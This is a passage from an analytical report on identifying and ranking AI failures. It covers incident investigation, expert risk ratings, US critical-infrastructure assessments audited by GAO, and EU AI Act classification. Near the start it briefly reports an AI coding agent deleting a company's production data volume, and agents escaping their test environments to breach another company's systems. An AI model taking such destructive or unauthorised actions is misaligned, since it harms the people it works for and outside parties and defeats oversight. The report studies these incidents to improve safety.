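| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A token that allowed deletion; no delay on Railway's side | The user's request, information the agent read, tool permissions and errors |
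| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Assuming that the volume belonged only to the test system | The model's written reasoning and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as an analytic label and do not assume that agents think as people do. Their categories can overlap, so a badly defined goal could count as a system factor or a contextual one. They recommend choosing whichever category makes it easiest to find a fix.

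The model's written reasoning and its actions are the most valuable records to keep because they can help identify all three kinds of cause. An explanation given afterwards is much weaker evidence. When PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed. The agent generated that reply after being told something was wrong, so the reply is not a record of how it chose the command. Even reasoning written at the time may not reflect how the model reached its decision, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge.

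They recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the model and system, basic information about the tools, and activity logs without sensitive details. Developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. Privacy concerns and storage costs limit how long they can keep them. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt for no storage at all. Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, so the evidence of a failure discovered five weeks later might already be gone.

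### How much depends on voluntary disclosure

The public knows about the deletions at PocketOS and Grigorev's company because Crane and Grigorev chose to describe them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, examines more serious recent cases in which agents left their testing environments and entered other companies' systems. The public learned of these cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies affected, not through mandatory reporting, although several jurisdictions already require some incident reports.

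In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The investigations were voluntary and limited, and Kara argues that they left important questions open.

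Failure maps that rely on disclosure can miss failures that were caught before they did harm. Of the 92 failures without an adversary in Kumar and colleagues' registry, 87 (95 per cent) caused actual harm. The true share is surely lower, very likely because companies that catch a bad command in time seldom tell anyone. The registry therefore has few examples of safeguards that worked.

Kara recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Near-miss reports would be especially useful for choosing interventions, because they could show which safeguard stopped a failure.

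Rules aimed only at the developers of the most advanced models would miss much of the evidence. Anthropic made the model that PocketOS used, but the token was in PocketOS's code, Cursor ran the agent, and Railway controlled the deletion delay and the backups. An investigator would need records from all four companies to reconstruct the whole chain of events.

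## Expert ratings of 24 risks across 14 sectors

Experts can rate risks that don't appear in any incident report, log or execution trace, including harms that have not happened yet. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study, which covers how severe each risk is, which sectors and people are exposed to it, and who should deal with it.

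### Three rounds of anonymous ratings

In the Delphi method, a panel anonymously answers the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the members see how the others answered and why, and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to dominate, and the feedback lets members who misread a question correct themselves.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, they saw anonymous comments, AI-generated summaries of those comments, and charts of the panel's ratings. The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping a rating easier than changing it.

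To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some ratings come from far fewer than 272 people. For example, 163 claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

### A taxonomy of risks rather than failure modes

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the same taxonomy for its risk domains.

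| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality (people no longer share basic facts) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence at scale; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
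| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones); dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

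Few of these risks are failure modes. False information and lack of robustness come close, but each covers many different failures. Competitive dynamics, a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, is a cause of failure, and unemployment is a harm.

A single event can therefore belong under several risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the event plausibly fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", two of the three risks with the highest severity scores. Experts also cited suicides linked to chatbots in their comments on both competitive dynamics and loss of human agency. Adding up the ratings would count such harms more than once.

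### How a severity distribution becomes a score

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no additional AI-specific measures, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. The table shows its thresholds for deaths and financial loss, with answers from two invented experts.

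| Level | Score | Deaths | Financial loss | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | None | Under $10,000 | 0% | 5% |
| Minor | 2 | None | $10,000 to $1 million | 10% | 15% |
| Substantial | 3 | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | 35% | 30% |
| Severe | 4 | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | 50% | 25% |
| Catastrophic | 5 | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | 5% | 25% |

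The mean severity is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability:

Expert A: (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.35) + (4 × 0.50) + (5 × 0.05) = 3.5

Expert B: (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.25) = 3.5

The two means are equal, although Expert B considers a catastrophe five times as likely. As in an FMEA, the scores only rank the levels. A catastrophe scores 5 and a substantial harm scores 3, but measured in deaths, a catastrophe is more than 10,000 times as large. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the mean to anyone worried mainly about the worst outcomes.

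That probability covers more than mass deaths, because financial losses can also reach the threshold. The "substantial" level starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, while the "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. This makes the catastrophic threshold comparatively easy to reach through financial losses alone. One expert put the threshold for scams at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and said that AI financial scams had already passed it. Another calculated that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also qualify, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

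Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the survey said it was too low. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one expert asked where to put them. Saeri and colleagues reply that a single scale for 24 such different risks will inevitably be somewhat imprecise, and that another level would have made the survey more demanding without adding much precision. The second point is doubtful, since fraud and cybercrime could plausibly cause losses in that gap.

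### Eighteen risks at or above 10 per cent

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The table shows the five with the highest mean severity. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which reflect differences among the experts but not the chance that they are all wrong in the same direction.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
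|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The five means are so close that their order matters little. The count of 18 could also easily change. The interval for false information extends below 10 per cent, and Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across that line. They call 10 per cent a reference level for comparison rather than an objective threshold. But they also argue for stronger controls on the grounds that many risk-governance frameworks would consider such a probability "intolerable". That argument requires the estimates to be roughly right in absolute terms,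 and they may not be accurate enough for that.

The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated from the count alone, because it depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If all 18 referred to the same disaster, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

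Five risks stayed above 10 per cent with pragmatic mitigations: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Every risk stayed at 5 per cent or more. The survey never specified the mitigations, so the fall for competitive dynamics, from about 17 to 7 per cent, may not mean that it is one of the best places to intervene. For dangerous capabilities, one expert imagined mandatory testing before release and limits on computing power. For overreliance, another objected to the words "cost-effective" and thought that substantial harm would follow unless society stopped putting cost first, as in nuclear safety. The difference between the scenarios therefore reflects experts' beliefs about both how well mitigations would work and whether anyone would carry them out.

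Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they thought a detailed one would make the experts rely on assumptions they might reject. They also caution that risks with high initial ratings could fall further. Both points are fair, but a government would learn more from a survey that named two or three policies and asked about each separately.

### Two sectors compared: health care and finance

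The experts also rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Across all the risks, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. MIT Sloan also lists health care and education among the especially exposed sectors. Agriculture and manufacturing, entertainment, and accommodation and food services use less AI and mostly received ratings of 2 or 3.

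MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings*, on the project's website, offers these ratings as practical guidance for questions such as "I'm in the healthcare sector — which AI risks should I focus on?" The table shows the risks that Saeri and colleagues highlight for health care and finance. They did not ask the experts about remedies, so the remedies in the last row are inferred from the risks.

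| | Health care | Finance and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted risks | Loss of privacy; discrimination; overreliance and unsafe use (median of 4 for each) | Fraud and scams; AI security vulnerabilities; AI system failures |
| Main reason given | Medical failures have immediate human costs | Direct attacks, and trouble with regulators when systems fail |
| Typical source of the failure | The provider's own use of AI | Often a criminal's use of AI |
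| Plausible intervention | Give a named person the time and duty to check outputs | Confirm unusual payments through a second channel |

A hospital can prevent many of its AI failures by choosing, testing and supervising its own systems. Even a bank that does all this perfectly can still be defrauded by someone using a cloned voice. A checklist shared across sectors that treats both problems as "AI risk" would hide this difference.

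The experts' reasons also concern different victims in different sectors. Health care scores highly because patients get hurt, while the reasons for finance concern losses and penalties for the firms. One expert pointed out that a bank is highly vulnerable to biased AI but that the person it wrongly refuses a loan is extremely vulnerable. Readers can't tell from the sector ratings which of the two the panel had in mind, so a 4 in health care and a 4 in finance may not mean the same thing.

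Some comments also show how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution. One expert described a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so that they miss out on transplants and some die. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or compare them with what would happen if doctors instead used a blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. In finance, another expert called insurers extremely vulnerable to environmental harm because natural disasters are changing faster than their risk models. That explains why insurers are exposed to climate risk, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from AI.

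Broad sectors can also hide exposed organisations. "Accommodation, food and other services" includes hotels and hairdressers, but also civic and religious organisations. The experts agreed almost unanimously that the sector has low vulnerability. One objected, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. An aid organisation that relied on its sector's rating could badly underestimate its own exposure.

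The ratings are most useful as a starting point for closer analysis. A hospital could learn from its sector's profile that overreliance is a risk, but it would need something like the radiotherapy FMEA to discover that nobody is responsible for validating contours. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, many sectors face overlapping risks. This suggests that hospitals and banks could share some safeguards, such as protection for personal data, and work separately on the risks that differ.

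### Those exposed and those expected to act

The experts rated seven kinds of actor for vulnerability and responsibility. Users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public, received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Companies that provide computing power or data mostly received a 2. The experts assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), rating both 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected stakeholders received a 2 or 3 for responsibility.

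Saeri and colleagues interpret this gap as an incentive problem. A developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. They note that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make the responsible parties in those fields act. They argue that AI largely lacks equivalents. Li and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the incidents they studied.

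The argument about incentives is sound, but the ratings support it less than they appear to. The survey defined affected stakeholders as those "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs", so this group was almost certain to score high on vulnerability and low on responsibility. The panel also included few people from the groups it held most responsible. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known, 12 worked for governments and 9 for leading AI companies.

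Responsibility combined who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm. Experts who disagreed were often talking about different parts of this definition. One compared governance actors to judges, who must hold criminals to account but are not responsible for the crimes. Another compared AI to a knife and argued that a manufacturer held liable for stabbings would make only blunt knives. A third, drawing on experience of deploying AI, argued that deployers should bear primary responsibility for privacy because they decide what data to collect, how long to keep it and which suppliers to use.

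The deployer's argument is persuasive because the ability to stop a harm matters most when choosing an intervention. A developer can offer a setting that deletes users' messages, but the hospital or bank has to switch it on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only about responsibility as a whole. A new survey with a separate question about who could stop each harm would come close to identifying the control points missing from most incident databases.

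### Overreliance: eighth or twentieth

Each of the 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent and disinformation and influence with 22.1 per cent. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity.

Only experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance rated its severity, but everyone could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may seem more prominent to people outside the field, or that the severity scale missed part of what worried the experts.

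The second explanation is quite convincing. None of the ten areas of harm covers psychological dependence or the loss of skill and judgement, whereas the MIT AI Incident Tracker's scale includes psychological and epistemic harm. One expert described overreliance as a slow erosion of judgement that "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse. Such harm is hard to express in deaths or dollars, even if it is serious.

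In the sector ratings, experts considered health care highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI, which ranks 20th of the 24 risks by severity. A hospital that worked down the severity ranking would address 19 other risks first, many of which it can do little about. A national government concerned with mass casualties could reasonably leave overreliance near the bottom.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* website lets users rank risks by the probability of catastrophe, by mean severity or by how much mitigations change the ratings. It ranks by the probability of catastrophe by default, which suits a government better than a hospital. Competitive dynamics ties for first by mean severity but ranks below power centralisation by the probability of catastrophe.

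### Beliefs and disagreement

Saeri and colleagues say that the probabilities summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

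The researchers preferred specialists because they thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks, so the comparisons between risks deserve more trust than the absolute figures. They add that the estimates broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is limited reassurance, since the true probability behind an estimate of 10 per cent could still be 1 per cent. Tournament forecasts are much lower, at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they concern disasters with far more deaths, around 800 million in one case, so they can't show whether the specialists' estimates are too high.

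The panel agreed most at the ends of the vulnerability scale. For the seven kinds of actor, it reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. Consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to fall within one point of the median. It also required more than 60 per cent to match the median exactly, according to the methods section, or more than 50 per cent, according to the supplement.

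The second condition explains part of the contrast. If the median is 5, more than half of the experts must have answered 5, so the 50 per cent version is met automatically. A median of 3 is possible even if only a quarter answered 3. Still, an organisation shouldn't treat a 3 as an agreed finding of moderate vulnerability, because it may reflect a split between experts who see a serious problem and experts who see hardly any.

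According to Saeri and colleagues, better evidence could settle many of the experts' disagreements about vulnerability, since these concern who is exposed to what. Disagreements about responsibility depend partly on values, such as how much to blame a distant supplier, so more data will not resolve them. On severity, the experts differed most over the chance of catastrophe, the number that also received the most attention.

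### Funding and use

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how the data were collected, analysed, interpreted or reported. Two people from the bank are among the 188 authors, many of whom served on the panel. Still, a bank has no obvious reason to want finance rated as one of the most vulnerable sectors.

CFO Dive gave finance executives a simplified version of the headline figure, reporting that rogue or weaponised AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or other catastrophic harm by 2030. The panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was about twice as high, and the financial loss alone would count as catastrophic. Peter Slattery, who co-authored the study, was more careful when Burnham interviewed him for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272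 experts*, saying, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

There is little evidence that the ratings have changed anyone's decisions. Burnham writes that policymakers and organisations use the Risk Repository to inform AI governance, but names none, and the repository existed before the ratings. Slattery advises companies to assess AI one business process at a time, which is more specific than the sector ratings. The survey did not cover which mitigations would work or what they would cost, so a company can use it to decide which risks to investigate but not which mitigations to buy. Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study to rate mitigations by effectiveness and tractability.

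## US critical infrastructure: 17 sector assessments that did not rank their risks

Two years before Saeri and colleagues surveyed their experts, President Biden gave US government agencies a similar task. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors by 29 January 2024 and every year after that. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as the power grid and the water supply, whose loss would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. The government divides it into 16 sectors and puts at least one agency in charge of each. The Treasury, for example, is responsible for financial services. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections.

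### Three groups of risk

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates the agencies' work. In late 2023 it gave them a template with sections for their method, their sector's uses of AI and the risks, and strategies to reduce those risks. It also gave them a preliminary list of risk categories in three groups:

- **Attacks using AI.** Someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical attack or a cyberattack, for example by tricking staff into revealing sensitive information.
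- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure, so that it does harm.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** Flaws in how people planned, built or introduced an AI system make it malfunction.

The groups are useful because they call for different defences. A water company that uses no AI can still suffer an attack in the first group. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, so the remedy was ordinary computer security.

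The third group depends much more on the operator's own choices. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* gives the examples of industrial process models that drift over time and AI that leads to safety procedures being bypassed. But the group is so broad that it would also cover the AI scribe's omitted allergy and most of the agent failures in Paul and Nandy's catalogue, which need quite different fixes.

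### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO selected six activities from existing federal guidance and checked whether each sector assessment included them. GAO calls an intervention a "mitigation strategy."

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
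| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks (threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact) | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk (likelihood and impact together) | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify interventions | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Link interventions to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies were best at listing uses of AI. They identified about 150 beneficial ones, which DHS sorted into ten categories. Operational awareness and performance optimisation had 22 uses each, and physical security had 5. These figures count the uses that agencies listed, not the power stations or hospitals that depend on each one.

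Most assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and impact, but only one gave the likelihood of its risks. Even that one must have left out another element, because GAO rated no assessment as complete on potential risks. The zero for level of risk is a little harsh, since describing the impact is half of the activity and GAO's definitions seem to allow a "partly addressed" for that. The auditors evidently treated the activity as all or nothing, which is defensible because ranking risks requires both their impact and their likelihood.

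GAO did not say which sectors had which gaps, because the information might be sensitive. But it published a total score for each sector, and these totals can be matched to the table above in only one way. The seven assessments that partly linked interventions to risks were those for communications, elections, emergency services, energy, health care, nuclear power and water. Only the government facilities assessment identified neither risks nor interventions. Surprisingly for an industry that routinely measures risk, financial services was among the ten sectors without any links.

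CISA analysed the assessments together, and DHS drew on that analysis for safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure operators in April 2024. The agencies' suggestions included validating data and models, having people monitor automated processes, and setting policies for AI use. Such advice does not need a ranking of risks, because it goes to every operator and each one decides what to do first.

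### Filling in the missing columns

One assessment discussed using AI to configure, manage, test and operate communication networks. According to GAO, it mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable but did not specify them. The table below shows what a fuller assessment might contain for one large internet provider, with one risk from each of the three groups. All the figures are invented.

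| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Linked intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-written message tricks an engineer into revealing a password | 200,000 customers lose service for 6 hours | Twice a year | A second login step |
| An attacker corrupts the data from which the network software learns | 5 million customers lose service for 12 hours | Once in 500 years | Tracking where the data came from |
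| AI software installs a faulty configuration | 2 million customers lose service for 3 hours | Once in 5 years | Testing each change on a copy of the network |

Most of the agencies had something like the first two columns, plus a separate list of interventions. With only that information, the provider would probably start with the corrupted data, which would cause its customers to lose 60 million hours of service, compared with 6 million for the faulty configuration and 1.2 million for the stolen password.

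Accounting for likelihood reverses the order. Multiplying impact by frequency, which a later section covers, gives 2.4 million lost hours a year for stolen passwords, 1.2 million for faulty configurations and 120,000 for corrupted data. Assuming the three interventions cost about the same and work equally well, the provider should choose the second login step if it can afford only one next year. The provider could not make that choice from the impact column alone. Without the last column, it might also assume that a second login step protects against faulty configurations, which it doesn't.

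These likelihoods do not need to be precise, because the order would stay the same even if data corruption were five times as likely as the provider thought. A rough estimate with a range would have been much more useful than no estimate.

DHS had the same problem on a larger scale. The 17 assessments gave it no common measure for deciding, for example, whether to fund AI testing in the water sector or the transport sector.

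GAO's own definitions of likelihood and impact suit the two groups of attacks but fit design failures badly. Its list of risk factors defines likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability, and impact as the harm from losing, exposing or altering information or from losing access to a system. These definitions come from computer security. If an AI controller opened a dam's gates at the wrong time, the valley could flood even though nobody had exploited a vulnerability and the information was intact. GAO defines the level of risk more broadly, as the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and an agency would do better to use that definition for all three groups.

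### Why all but one assessment left out likelihood

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that AI was changing quickly. David Hinchman, who directed the audit, said agencies also "don't have a lot of historical data" about AI risks to infrastructure, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DHS Needs to Hone AI Risk Assessment for Critical Infrastructure*. GAO added that DHS's guidance did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or the links between risks and interventions.

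The incomplete guidance best explains the results. Agencies did well on the three activities for which the template had clear sections and poorly on everything it left out. A lack of data would justify wide ranges, but it does not explain why 16 of the 17 assessments gave no likelihood. Saeri and colleagues' panel later estimated probabilities for 24 AI risks despite having little data, and readers can compare those estimates even though they are debatable.

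GAO also suggests that agencies failed to link interventions to risks partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. This is less convincing, because an agency can tell that a second login step addresses stolen passwords without knowing how often passwords are stolen. The level of risk matters when choosing between interventions.

Infrastructure policy has also long focused on consequences alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the legal definition, in place since 2001, treats a system as critical if its loss would be debilitating, however unlikely. Early attempts to list such systems went badly. The national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually.

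DHS later set minimum thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effects on national security. By May 2021 the list contained 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. CISA and others told GAO in 2022 that the results were of little use. Ranking by consequence can shorten a list, but officials deciding what to fund also need to know how likely each loss is and what would prevent it.

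### The department's promise

In August 2024, before GAO published its report, CISA sent the agencies a revised template. The new template had them link interventions to specific uses of AI and express risks in numbers, such as percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template closed most of the gaps but still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. According to CISA officials, a framework DHS issued in November 2024 addressed impact but not likelihood.

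GAO recommended that DHS quickly complete the guidance and share it with every agency. DHS agreed. In a letter dated 2 December 2024, it promised additional guidance with "consequence and likelihood scoring" and advice on assessing how widely a sector had adopted AI and how much control people kept. Information about adoption would have been especially valuable because it could have supplied part of the denominator needed to calculate failure rates, which incident databases lack.

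DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the agencies' second assessments were due at the end of January. It said it would keep discussing the new approach with the agencies in the meantime.

### After the order was gone

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due, so the agencies no longer had to assess AI risks every year. GAO's follow-up does not mention a second round, and the assessments probably ended after the first.

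DHS has not completed the guidance either. In March 2025 another executive order called for state and local governments to take more responsibility for infrastructure. DHS told GAO that it had paused a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while the government reviewed its policies. It did not expect final guidance from that review before June 2026. GAO still lists its recommendation as open, and as of February 2026 DHS estimated that it would meet it by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised.

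A second round would also have been harder. For the first, nearly all the agencies had consulted the councils that represent private companies in each sector. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that had let officials and companies discuss infrastructure problems confidentially, which provoked a backlash from experts and operators (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). In July 2026 CISA set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, to expand information sharing (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). It could help agencies collect the missing data on AI failures, if companies are willing to share them.

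CISA has less capacity to help than it used to. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the agency decided to end the assessments because of workload concerns. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that its latest strategy includes a yearlong review of its services as it rebuilds after staffing cuts.

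A 2021 law still requires the responsible agencies to assess risks to their sectors and help manage them, and an agency could count AI among those risks. But the duty does not guarantee a useful assessment. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (November 2026) examined how the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration had carried out the law's 16 requirements as they apply to the cybersecurity of food and farming. The agencies had met most of them but fell short on five, which concerned information sharing and emergency preparedness. Both blamed a lack of money and staff.

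Some agencies are still working on AI, but with a different emphasis. The Department of Energy now has a programme to promote innovation in AI for energy security, described in its *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. An electricity company that wants to know which AI failure to prevent first will have to estimate the likelihoods itself. This is easier for the company than for a federal agency, because the company has its own maintenance records and outage logs and knows where it uses AI.

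## The EU AI Act: a legal map of sectors and uses

Unlike the US assessments, which listed risks without ranking them, the European Union's AI Act ranks them in law. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, requires some others to be disclosed as AI, and barely regulates the rest. The heavy duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and less on deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

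### Two routes to heavy duties

Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product before sale. These laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes these AI systems as inheriting their status from the product. Radiotherapy contouring software would normally be high-risk by this route.

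The second route, in Article 6(2), is a closed list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas qualifies only if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to determine a system's intended purpose from its manuals, contracts and advertising. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose can include the listed high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not change this if the marketing promotes them.

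### Areas crossed with tasks

Each row of the table pairs a listed use with a similar one outside the list. Most of the examples come from the draft guidelines.

| Area | Listed as high-risk | Similar use outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Ranking applicants for an employer | Ranking vacancies for a job-seeker |
| Biometrics | Searching for a face in a crowd | Matching a traveller's face to their own passport |
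| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Assessing for the police whether someone will reoffend | Detecting money laundering for an accounting firm's own compliance |
| Justice | Helping a judge research the law | Helping a lawyer research the law |

The systems in the two columns have different users and uses, but they can fail in the same way. A tool that undervalues foreign degrees makes the same mistake whether it ranks applicants or vacancies. To justify treating recruitment more strictly, the European Commission cites the employer's greater power and information and what is at stake for the applicant.

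The last row leaves out the best-documented failure in this field, the invented citations in Charlotin's database. Annex III covers research tools for judges and people acting on their behalf, but not tools for lawyers. That choice is defensible because courts can punish careless lawyers, though it means the list does not track the number of recorded failures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the classification as the product of an abstract risk assessment by the legislature and the Commission.

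Failures become important once a system is on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, names the problems that the high-risk duties address. They include bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A provider still has to work out which of these its system is most likely to have, for example with an FMEA.

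The Act comes closest to sorting systems by failure in its definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, even if nobody designed it as a safety device. The test is based on how severe a failure would be, regardless of how often the component fails.

Annex III also covers systems that monitor workers, evaluate them or help decide on their dismissal, so software like Amazon Flex's would probably be high-risk in Europe. Amazon's reply that human managers make the final decision would not change that, because under the draft guidelines a system "makes" a decision if the person who formally takes it relies significantly on the system's output. The draft also treats the permanent suspension of a platform worker's account much like a dismissal.

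### Four exemptions and one exception

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system whose task has little influence on the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- **Narrow procedural task.** It sorts school applications by the grade applied for, for example, without judging the applicants.
- **Improving finished human work.** It flags contradictions in a completed report but does not reach a different conclusion.
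- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** It shows that a teacher's grades depart from earlier ones, and a person reviews the difference properly before changing anything.
- **Preparatory task.** It finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim without assessing the claim.

These exemptions do not apply to the product-safety route or to any system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. Recording an applicant's age is not necessarily profiling, but using it to predict how long they will stay in the job would be.

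Providers cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that each look harmless. If one module extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with the job and a third sorts the results, the Commission would assess the three together. The same applies to AI agents whose combined actions serve a listed purpose. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

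### Three recruitment tools

The table classifies three tools from the draft guidelines, assuming each meets the Act's definition of an AI system. A scheduler that only follows fixed rules might not meet it.

| Question | CV ranker | Interview scheduler | Audit of past hiring |
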